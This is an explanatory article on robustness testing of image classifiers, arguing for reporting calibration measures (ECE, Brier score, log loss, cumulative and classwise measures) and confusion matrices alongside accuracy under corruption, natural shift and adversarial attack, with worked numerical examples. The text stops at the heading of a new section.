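# Reporting calibration and confusion matrices alongside accuracy when testing the robustness of classifiers

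## What accuracy under attack or corruption leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "truck" for a photograph. Developers normally measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right, on test data that resemble the training data. A robustness test usually measures accuracy again under harder conditions. The inputs may be blurred or noisy, they may come from a new place or population, or an attacker may have altered them.

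Calibration and confusion matrices describe the errors that accuracy only counts. Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence in its predictions and how often those predictions are right. A confusion matrix shows which classes the classifier predicted for each true class. Both are older than modern neural networks, but neither is a routine part of robustness testing. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes the standard evaluation of a new model in research on attacks as accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under a standardized attack. The most robust model in its survey for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, scores 93.6% and 75.28%, so it misclassifies about one attacked image in four. These scores don't show how confident the model is in those errors or which classes they fall in.

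### From an input to a prediction and a confidence

For each input, a neural-network classifier with $K$ classes computes one score per class. These scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest $p_k$, and the confidence is that largest value. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the same definitions to study whether such confidences can be read as probabilities of being correct. Softmax outputs sum to one whatever the logits are, but the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

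Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and the logits for a picture are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The probabilities are then 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the prediction is "cat" with confidence 0.66. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 would also give "cat", but with confidence 0.94. If the picture shows a dog, either prediction counts as one error in the accuracy.

### Three kinds of robustness test

Testers change the inputs mainly through corruption, natural shift and adversarial attack. Each specific setting, such as fog at a given severity or an attack with a given budget, is a test condition, and so is clean data.

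A corruption is a change, such as blur or noise, that takes no account of the classifier. Let $f$ be the classifier, $C$ a set of corruptions, and $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ the test images with their true classes. The average accuracy over corruptions is

$$A_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(c(x_i)) = y_i\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is the quantity that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call corruption robustness, with one simplification. Their definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. Since nobody knows those frequencies well, the usual practice is to weight all corruptions equally.

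The same paper introduced ImageNet-C, long the standard corruption test for image classifiers. It applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), and each has five severities, for a total of 75 test conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize the results as a "mean corruption error". For each type, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network, so that very destructive corruptions do not dominate. They then average the 15 ratios. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scores 76.7 on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. This score combines all 75 conditions but is still based only on counts of right and wrong predictions.

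Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that models trained on images from the web have already seen plenty of blur and compression, so a high score on ImageNet-C may now reflect exposure rather than an ability to cope with unfamiliar distortions. They propose six deliberately artificial distortions instead, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. This changes the set $C$ in the accuracy formula but not the formula itself.

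In a natural shift, the test data come from a different source, place, device or population than the training data, and the tester computes ordinary accuracy on the unedited images. For example, researchers built ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's procedure to collect new test images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. A good result on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will perform in a new hospital or with a new camera.

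Taori and colleagues also show that accuracy under shift is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy. In their hypothetical example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it lost 14 points, compared with five for the first.

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, chosen to make a particular classifier fail. The tester fixes a budget $\varepsilon$ that limits the size of the change $\delta$. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right whatever change within the budget the attacker makes:

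$$A_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\}$$

The minimum is inside the sum because the attacker may choose a different change for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich put it outside, which, taken literally, would make the attacker use a single change on all of them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard for attacks, lets the attacker choose a change for each image. A common budget there for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the maximum norm, meaning the attacker may alter every pixel value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

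Average accuracy is easy to estimate by sampling, but robust accuracy is harder to measure because an exact answer would need a search through all permitted changes to every image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker looks for it directly. In practice, testers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still classified correctly. A better attack might cause errors on some of these, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. AutoAttack, the standard on RobustBench, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images still classified correctly after the earlier ones.

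### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

In an invented example, classifiers A and B are tested on the same 1,000 corrupted images, 100 from each of ten classes, and each gets 700 right. A's mean confidence is 0.72 and B's is 0.95. A makes 30 errors in every class, while B makes 90 in each of two classes and 15 in each of the other eight.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
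| Mean confidence | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +0.02 | +0.25 |
| Accuracy in the two weakest classes | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy in the other eight classes | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A and B tie on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. If the classes are ten crop diseases and the corruption is a smeared phone lens, a grower who uses A gets a wrong diagnosis three times in ten, whichever disease the crop has, though A's average confidence is a fair indication of that error rate. B is wrong less often than A for eight of the diseases, but nine times in ten for the other two.

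B's errors also have high confidence on average. Its confidences over the 1,000 images add up to 950. The 700 correct predictions contribute at most 700 of that, since no confidence exceeds 1. The 300 errors therefore contribute at least 250, so their mean confidence is at least 0.83. A rule such as "ask an agronomist when the confidence is below 0.8" would miss many of them. The same calculation gives no useful lower bound for the confidence of A's errors. It may be low, in which case the rule would work well, but the averages alone are not enough to tell.

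A and B have the same accuracy, 70%, only on the test's mix of classes, so which classifier is better depends on how common each disease is where it will be used. If the two diseases that B classifies poorly do not occur in the region, B's accuracy there is 85%, against 70% for A. If they make up half of all cases, B's accuracy falls to 47.5% and A's stays at 70%.

Calibration captures the difference in confidence. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value of $p$, a fraction $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. B is overconfident, because its average confidence is 25 points above its accuracy. A might be calibrated, but the small gap between its averages doesn't guarantee it, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. Measures such as the expected calibration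 error (ECE) therefore compare confidence with accuracy separately at different confidence levels.

A confusion matrix shows how a classifier's accuracy differs between classes. In scikit-learn's *confusion_matrix*, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of items from class $i$ that the classifier predicted as class $j$, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal. Each row of A's matrix has 70 on the diagonal and 30 spread over the other columns. B's matrix has 85 on the diagonal in eight rows and 10 in the other two.

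The matrix also shows which classes the errors went to, which accuracy by class does not. If B mistakes one disease for another that needs the same treatment, the 90 errors may do little harm. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware detectors, whose operators may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless and not about the reverse, and so about only one cell of a two-by-two matrix.

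Confusion matrices began with human listeners, in what was effectively a robustness test. In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) had people identify 16 spoken consonants through noise and filters, and counted how often each consonant was mistaken for each of the others. The confusions followed consistent patterns under noise or when the high frequencies were removed, but were scattered almost at random when the low frequencies were removed.

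A classifier can lose the same amount of accuracy under two test conditions but be much more overconfident in one of them. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognize broad categories, then tested them on kinds of object or animal within those categories that were absent from training. For comparison, they corrupted familiar images just enough to reduce accuracy by the same amount. ResNet-50's average confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption but by only 9.9 points on the unfamiliar kinds, which left it much more overconfident on the unfamiliar kinds than on the corrupted images.

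Overall accuracy can hide differences in error rates between classes and groups. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that labeled faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. A confusion matrix alone would have shown only part of this difference, because skin type was not one of the classes.

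An accurate model can still do poorly on other measures, such as calibration. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities and found that adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training data, improved robustness to attack but made accuracy more uneven across classes. They measured that unevenness on clean images, so the result does not show which classes fail under attack. A separate paper with the same short title, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), compared pretrained networks on satellite-image tasks. When the training data shrank from 75% of the full set to 1%, the networks' ranking by accuracy stayed fairly stable (Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ = 0.75), while their ranking by calibration changed much more ($\tau$ = 0.28).

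### One saved table of predictions

Both extra reports are cheap, because the test has already produced everything they need. To score an image, the classifier must compute its class probabilities. The tester has only to save them, together with the true label and the test condition. In this invented extract, one picture of a dog appears under three conditions:

| Test condition | True label | p(cat) | p(dog) | p(fox) |
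|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | dog | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Fog, severity 3 | dog | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Attack, budget 8/255 | dog | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A tester can compute accuracy, calibration and the confusion matrix from saved class probabilities and true labels, without the classifier or the images. The saved data has one row per image. For each test condition, the tester selects its rows and finds the largest probability in each, which gives the prediction and the confidence. Accuracy is the share of rows where the prediction equals the true label. Calibration compares the confidences with how often the predictions are correct. The confusion matrix counts the rows for each combination of true and predicted class.

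Robuscope, a web tool from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, reports calibration and confusions alongside accuracy. According to its instructions, *Upload and Evaluate your Model*, users upload a file with the class probabilities and true label of each item, and can mark the dataset as standard, corrupted or outside the model's scope. The instructions recommend at least 30 items per class. A sample report, *Results of the Robustness Evaluation*, gives an accuracy of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.04 for a CIFAR-10 file, then analyses the confusions, including how confident the wrong predictions were.

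Storage is seldom an obstacle. Saving 1,000 class probabilities for each of ImageNet-C's 50,000 images under all 75 conditions takes 3.75 billion numbers, or about 7.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. Saving only the predicted class and its confidence would shrink this several hundredfold and still be enough to report accuracy, calibration and confusion matrices, but it would rule out most later recalibration, which needs the full set of probabilities.

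Attacks need a little more care, because the altered images exist only while the attack runs. The standard call in RobustBench's software returns a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy. A tester who also wants calibration and a confusion matrix has to save the probabilities for each final attacked image during the run, preferably with the name of the attack that produced it, or else rerun the attack, which takes a lot of computation.

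Outsiders usually cannot supply the missing information because few researchers publish such tables. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results, and they ask researchers to release results for each item. Three years later, the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) again called for item-level results, along with the test conditions. It came with a public repository of more than 10.7 million model responses in a common format.

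## How calibration is measured and where the measures mislead

Once a tester has saved the class probabilities and true labels for each test condition, most calibration measures take only a few lines of code. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, states that scientific papers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is easy to misread when the test set is small or the accuracy is low, and robustness tests often have both problems.

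### Expected calibration error, step by step

For each test condition, the tester sorts the predictions into groups with similar confidence and works out each group's accuracy and mean confidence. ECE is the average absolute difference between the two, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, $n_m$ the number of predictions in group $m$, and $n$ the total. Most papers use 15 groups of equal width, so that each covers the same stretch of the scale from 0 to 1. In an invented case, 1,000 predictions fall into only three groups:

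| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 | 0.075 |
| All 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.72 | +0.09 | 0.150 |

The ECE is 0.15, but the signed confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set) is only +0.09. The two overconfident groups contribute 0.12 to both figures, while the underconfident group adds 0.03 to the ECE and subtracts 0.03 from the signed gap. The two figures have the same size only when every group errs in the same direction. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the overconfident and underconfident parts separately, which is more informative than either total.

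A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each group of predictions. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. In the invented case, the first point lies above it and the other two below. Many papers draw bars instead of points, and Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, explain how these can mislead. In their example, the bar for predictions between 0 and 0.1 has a height of 0.08. The mean prediction in that group is 0.02, so the gap is 0.06, but a perfectly calibrated classifier with a mean prediction of 0.08 would produce the same bar. Plotting each group as a point at its mean confidence avoids the problem. Printing the group's size next to the point also helps, since a group of eight predictions can land almost anywhere.

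### Calibration class by class

ECE uses only the confidence in the predicted class, and it pools all classes. Suppose a classifier makes equally many "cat" and "dog" predictions at a confidence of 0.8, and 95% of the "cat" predictions but only 65% of the "dog" predictions are correct. Overall, 80% are correct, which matches the confidence, so these predictions add nothing to the ECE.

The classwise calibration error keeps the classes apart. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, define it as

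$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{mk}}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_{mk}-\text{conf}_{mk}\bigr|$$

For each class $k$, the tester groups all inputs by the probability the classifier gave to $k$, whether or not it predicted $k$. Within each group $m$, $\text{conf}_{mk}$ is the mean of those probabilities and $\text{acc}_{mk}$ is the share of inputs that belong to $k$. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give a medical example of why to include the classes the classifier did not predict. If a classifier puts the chance of a benign tumor at 50% and of an aggressive cancer at 10%, the doctor needs the 10% to be right as well.

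The choice of measure can change how much a recalibration method appears to help. Nixon and colleagues applied histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group on held-out data. On CIFAR-10, ECE fell by about 70%, from 0.024 to 0.007, but a version of ECE computed class by class fell by only about 30%, from 0.030 to 0.021. On ImageNet, ECE fell by nearly 80% and the class-by-class version by about 20%.

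However, classwise error needs far more data. With ten classes and 15 groups, there are 150 averages to estimate. With 1,000 classes, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero and outweigh the rest, so Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out those below a threshold such as 0.01.

### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures need no groups. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ for input $i$, and let $y_{ik}$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Then

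$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_{i,\text{true}}$$

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses the Brier score alongside ECE in its tests on shifted images. Lower is better for both scores. In the earlier extract, the true class of the dog picture got a probability of 0.90 on the clean image, 0.24 in fog and 0.02 under attack. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.02, 1.02 and 1.90, and the log losses are 0.11, 1.43 and 3.91. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but log loss has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million for the true class gives a log loss of 13.8, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average on a small test set.

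Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no forecaster can improve the expected score by reporting anything other than the true probability. To see why this holds for the Brier score, take the simple version that compares the confidence $c$ with a 1 for a right prediction and a 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

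which is smallest at $c=q$. The absolute error $|c-\text{outcome}|$ looks just as reasonable but is not proper. With $q=0.7$, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The same simple version of the Brier score splits into three parts. If the predictions in each group share one confidence, $w_m$ is the group's share of all predictions and $a$ is the overall accuracy, then

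$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_m w_m(\text{acc}_m-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Resolution is large when the classifier is right much more often in some groups than in others. In the invented example, the sum is 0.0225 − 0.0076 + 0.2016 = 0.2165. A classifier with the same accuracy and a constant confidence of 0.72 would score 0.2016, which is better. The example's confidences distinguish right answers from wrong ones only weakly, so the resolution term (0.0076) is too small to offset the miscalibration term (0.0225). Log loss can be split in a similar way, and Berta and colleagues note that the same is true of every other proper score.

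The last term matters for robustness tests because it depends on accuracy alone. When fog lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%, the term rises from 0.09 to 0.21, even if calibration stays perfect. A worse Brier score in fog is therefore not evidence of miscalibration by itself, and the tester has to check the calibration part separately.

### How the grouping changes the result

Suppose the tester in the invented case merges the two lower groups. The new group has 500 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.64, and the ECE drops from 0.15 to 0.09 although no prediction has changed. Merging groups can lower ECE, because gaps of opposite sign cancel, but it can never raise it.

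Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, grouping predictions can only understate the true calibration error. For any fixed set of groups, they constructed a case in which the grouped error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. The effect is less extreme in real classifiers, but it still appears. They recalibrated an ImageNet network with 64.3% accuracy and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 groups and at least twice that with finer groups.

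With groups of equal width, one or two groups usually supply most of the ECE, as Nixon and colleagues observe, because neural networks' confidences cluster near the top of the scale. Narrower groups let fewer errors cancel out, but each holds fewer predictions, so its measured accuracy is noisier. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) finds that even with the best compromise, the bias shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test images, so halving it takes eight times as many images.

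*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem that every method of estimating the squared calibration error is far off on average for some data, however large the sample. Every estimate therefore rests on an assumption about the data, usually that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

### Why small test sets exaggerate the error

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier, whose true ECE is zero, will usually have a measured ECE above zero, because the measured accuracy of each group of predictions varies by chance. Suppose a test set gives 15 groups of 100 predictions, and the true accuracy in every group is 80%. The measured accuracy of a group then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=0.04$. The average absolute deviation of a roughly normal quantity is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected ECE is about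 0.03. With 25 predictions per group it would be about 0.06. The noise doesn't average out across groups because ECE takes absolute values before adding. Kängsepp and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting, since the tester in effect fits a curve to the test labels and then uses the same labels to measure the curve's distance from the diagonal.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating classifiers with known calibration error and confidences modeled on those of real networks. The bias was worst for the best-calibrated classifiers. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) found the same pattern and concluded that ECE does not reliably show how much a recalibration method has helped. Roelofs and colleagues also found that the bias affects which recalibration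 method looks best. When they compared three methods on each of ten trained networks, the usual ECE gave the same best method as their best estimate of the true error for only three networks, while a less biased version did so for seven.

In a robustness test, the bias also changes with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated classifier shows an ECE of about 0.017 if the true accuracy in the groups of 100 is 95%, and about 0.039 if it is 60%. A corruption that lowers accuracy can therefore more than double the measured error without affecting calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives this dependence for a squared version of ECE, where the bias is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction.

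A small test set can also raise the ECE, even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. With 15 groups of equal size and 80% accuracy, such a classifier has an ECE of about 0.01 on 10,000 clean images and about 0.055 on 500 shifted ones. To estimate this noise floor for any test set, a tester can keep the classifier's confidences, randomly mark each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, and compute the ECE. The average over a thousand repeats is the ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated classifier with those confidences.

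### Useless confidences and accuracy below 50%

A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidences aren't useful. Kumar and colleagues imagine a dataset of half cats and half dogs, and a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences don't help the user distinguish cats from dogs. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about any classifier that ignores its input and always uses each class's frequency as its probability.

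Two classifiers can both have 80% accuracy and an ECE of zero but differ in how useful their confidence is. Suppose the first always has a confidence of 0.80, while the second has 0.95 on three quarters of the images and 0.35 on the rest. Only the second lets a user pick out the doubtful cases. The simple Brier score, which includes resolution, is 0.16 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Risk-coverage curves, which show the error rate at each confidence threshold, also reveal the difference. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies how well recalibration transfers between domains, uses Brier score and log loss as its main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

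Under a strong attack or shift, accuracy can fall below 50%, and ECE then becomes hard to interpret. In a two-class task, confidence is the larger of the two probabilities and is always at least 0.5, so a classifier with 30% accuracy must have an ECE of at least 0.20. With more classes the minimum confidence is lower, but a ranking by ECE may still largely repeat the ranking by accuracy, because ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy when every confidence group is overconfident.

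*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests a small classifier that judges whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The classifier's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an outside benchmark, where its accuracy was 14%. Choosing a new decision threshold on the benchmark raised accuracy to 87%. ECE alone would not have shown that changing the threshold could correct most of the wrong decisions. When accuracy is low, reporting mean confidence and accuracy side by side is clearer.

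ECE also leaves out more of the relevant information as accuracy falls. If most predictions are wrong, the true class is often in second or third place, and ECE ignores the probabilities there. Nixon and colleagues found that ECE became a poorer approximation of the full calibration error when they added wrong labels to the data, which made such cases more common. Brier score, log loss and classwise error all include these probabilities.

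### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest change is to use groups of equal size instead of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues found a smaller bias with equal-size groups for every grouped measure they tried. Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods using between 10 and 50 groups, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 for equal-size groups and 0.37 for equal-width ones. However, the boundaries of equal-size groups depend on the data, so the top group covers a different range of confidence on clean images than on foggy ones. The lowest group can also be very wide, which again lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within it.

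Roelofs and colleagues also use the data to choose the number of groups. Their "sweep" increases the number of equal-size groups one at a time and stops before accuracy falls from any group to the next. In their realistic simulations, its bias was about 30% lower than the best debiased estimator's. But the sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, and they argue for this only where the test data resemble the training data. In the invented case, accuracy dips in the middle, so the sweep would stop at three groups of 333, mix the underconfident predictions with overconfident ones, and give an estimate of about 0.11 instead of 0.15. Such a dip is quite possible under attack, so the assumption needs checking there.

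A debiased estimator subtracts the noise that a group of a given size should produce. For squared gaps, each group contributes

$$(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2-\frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m-1}$$

Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of test images this estimate needs grows with the square root of the number of groups, rather than in proportion to the number of groups. However, the estimate is on a squared scale, so it can't be compared with published ECEs. It can also be negative, and gaps between confidence and accuracy within a group still cancel.

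Cumulative measures use no groups at all. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, sort the predictions from least to most confident and keep a running total:

$$C_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r_j-c_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the confidence and $r_j$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure is the largest absolute value of $C_k$. The Kuiper measure is the distance between its highest and lowest values, counting the starting value of zero. In the invented case the total rises to +0.03 after the first 200 predictions, falls to −0.015 after 500 and ends at −0.09, which is the signed confidence gap with its sign reversed. The two measures are therefore 0.09 and 0.12.

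Their main advantage is that their noise level is known. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expected values for these 1,000 predictions would be about 0.014 and 0.018, so chance cannot explain the results. They also have no adjustable setting that could be chosen to flatter the classifier. One drawback is that gaps of alternating sign along the confidence scale partly cancel. Another is that the values are harder to explain to a user than an average gap, such as "off by 15 points on average". A Kuiper value of 0.12 means that the worst stretch of the scale contributes 0.12 to the total miscalibration.

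Chatterjee and Barber also sort the predictions, but multiply each prediction's error $r_j-c_j$ by that of its neighbor and average the products. Neighbors have almost the same confidence, so any real gap is nearly the same for both, while their random errors are independent and cancel on average. The result, rankECE, estimates the average squared gap without requiring a choice of groups. In tests on four models that classify product reviews, with samples of 100 to 10,000, it was closer to the reference value than grouped estimates were. Like the debiased estimator, it is on a squared scale and can be negative in a particular sample.

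Smooth calibration error replaces the hard boundaries between groups with gradual weighting. One definition takes the largest average of $w(c)\,(r-c)$ over all weight functions $w$ that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the confidence. A small change in the confidences then causes only a small change in the result, whereas in ordinary ECE it can move a prediction into a different group. Błasiok and Nakkiran's practical version sets the amount of smoothing automatically. The drawback is that these methods measure new quantities instead of giving better estimates of ECE.

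Berta and colleagues propose a more direct estimate, V-ECE, which fits a recalibration model on part of the test data and measures how much it improves a suitable loss on the rest. A larger improvement indicates worse original calibration. To compare estimators against a known true error, they took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers and drew new labels from known probabilities. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. For the ordinary absolute error, however, plain ECE with 15 equal-size groups was statistically as accurate as the default V-ECE, while equal-width ECE and the smooth version were less accurate. Most of these classifiers worked on tabular data and were already well calibrated, so the ranking may not hold for badly shifted images. V-ECE also tends to be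 too low, with a median of 84% of the true absolute error, and it requires fitting a model for every test condition.

### The 2026 critique: are all gaps equally bad?

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object to the way ECE weights its gaps. A gap of 0.05 counts the same at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.95. In the first case the classifier is wrong 50% of the time instead of 45%, a modest difference. In the second it is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%, so a user who relies on it meets twice as many errors as expected. They propose to measure each gap relative to the error rate that the confidence implies. Their Calibrated Size Ratio is

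$$\text{CSR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

The ratio has an expected value of 1 for a calibrated classifier, because a fraction $1-c$ of the predictions at confidence $c$ are wrong and each wrong prediction adds $1/(1-c)$. Values above 1 indicate overconfidence. In the invented example the ratio is 2.6. The group at 0.95 contributes 2.0 of this, but only half of the ECE.

They also prove that a small ECE does not limit how large this ratio can be. For any $n$ predictions with at least one wrong, confidences can be assigned so that ECE is below $1/n$ and CSR is arbitrarily large. The proof gives one wrong prediction a confidence just below 1 and calibrates the rest. With 1,000 predictions and a confidence of 0.999999 for the wrong one, that error adds 1,000 to the CSR and less than 0.001 to the ECE.

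The proof is correct, but it relies on a single prediction. Whether one extreme error in a thousand should dominate the result depends on the application, and most users would act the same way on a confidence of 0.999 as on one of 0.999999. Log loss already penalizes such errors more moderately; in a two-class task, this error would add about 0.014 to the average loss.

Two supporting claims in the paper are weaker. The first is that ECE mostly reflects low-confidence predictions because those groups are the fullest. Nixon and colleagues and Roelofs and colleagues found the opposite for image networks, whose predictions fall mostly in the highest-confidence group. The second is that the standard recalibration methods aim to minimize ECE. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, the two methods tested in the paper, normally minimize log loss or squared error.

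Martin-Maroto and colleagues trained classifiers on 15 datasets and flagged those whose CSR exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation. They flagged six without recalibration, three after Platt scaling and 11 after isotonic regression, which can give wrong predictions a confidence of exactly 1. The ratio is useful because ECE can miss this danger, but it is also fragile. The average CSR after isotonic regression was about 326,000, which reflects how close to 1 the largest confidences were allowed to come more than how often the classifiers erred.

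The ratio is also noisiest at high confidence, where it should help most. If the top 500 predictions in the invented case had a confidence of 0.999, a calibrated classifier would average half an error among them, and a single error would add 1.0 to the CSR. The paper acknowledges that confidences near 1 and small samples need more study. The critique gives a good reason to look at confident errors separately. The CSR can flag them in a large test set but is too unstable to replace ECE in a small one.

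### Measuring calibration on a small shifted test set

Labeled data from a new hospital or camera may amount to a few hundred images, which limits how small a calibration error can be detected. Suppose there are 500 images with the same mix of confidences as in the invented case, and the classifier is overconfident by the same amount everywhere. The signed confidence gap has a standard error of about 0.016 under perfect calibration, so a gap of just over 0.03 can be distinguished from chance. The gap must be nearly 0.04 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure to detect it, and about 0.11 for the test based on rankECE. Roelofs and colleagues found a similar limit for grouped measures. With fewer than 500 images they could reliably detect only errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 images.

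The signed gap, with a confidence interval, is therefore the first number to report. A cumulative measure, preferably Kuiper's, should accompany it, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others in the signed gap. The Brier score and log loss also suit small test sets, especially for comparing two classifiers. The tester can subtract one classifier's score from the other's on each image, which removes much of the noise caused by some images being harder than others.

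ECE needs more care at this size. Fifteen groups would hold 33 images each, so five to eight groups of equal size are a better choice, and the noise floor from the simulation should appear next to the result. Ten classes leave about 50 images each, too few to split into groups for classwise error. The tester can still compute a signed gap for each class, comparing the average probability the classifier gives that class with how common the class is, as long as they treat small differences as noise.

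To compare a set of 500 shifted images with clean data, the tester should draw 500 clean images at random, compute the same measures, and repeat this many times. This removes the part of the difference that comes from sample size, but not the part that comes from lower accuracy. The tester can estimate that part by running the noise-floor simulation separately for the clean and the shifted images.

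## Confidence under corruption and natural shift

When a corruption or natural shift lowers a classifier's accuracy, its confidence usually falls by less, so most classifiers become more overconfident as conditions get harder. The main exceptions are classifiers that are underconfident on clean data. Their ECE can fall under shift, but this often isn't a real improvement.

### Why confidence stays high

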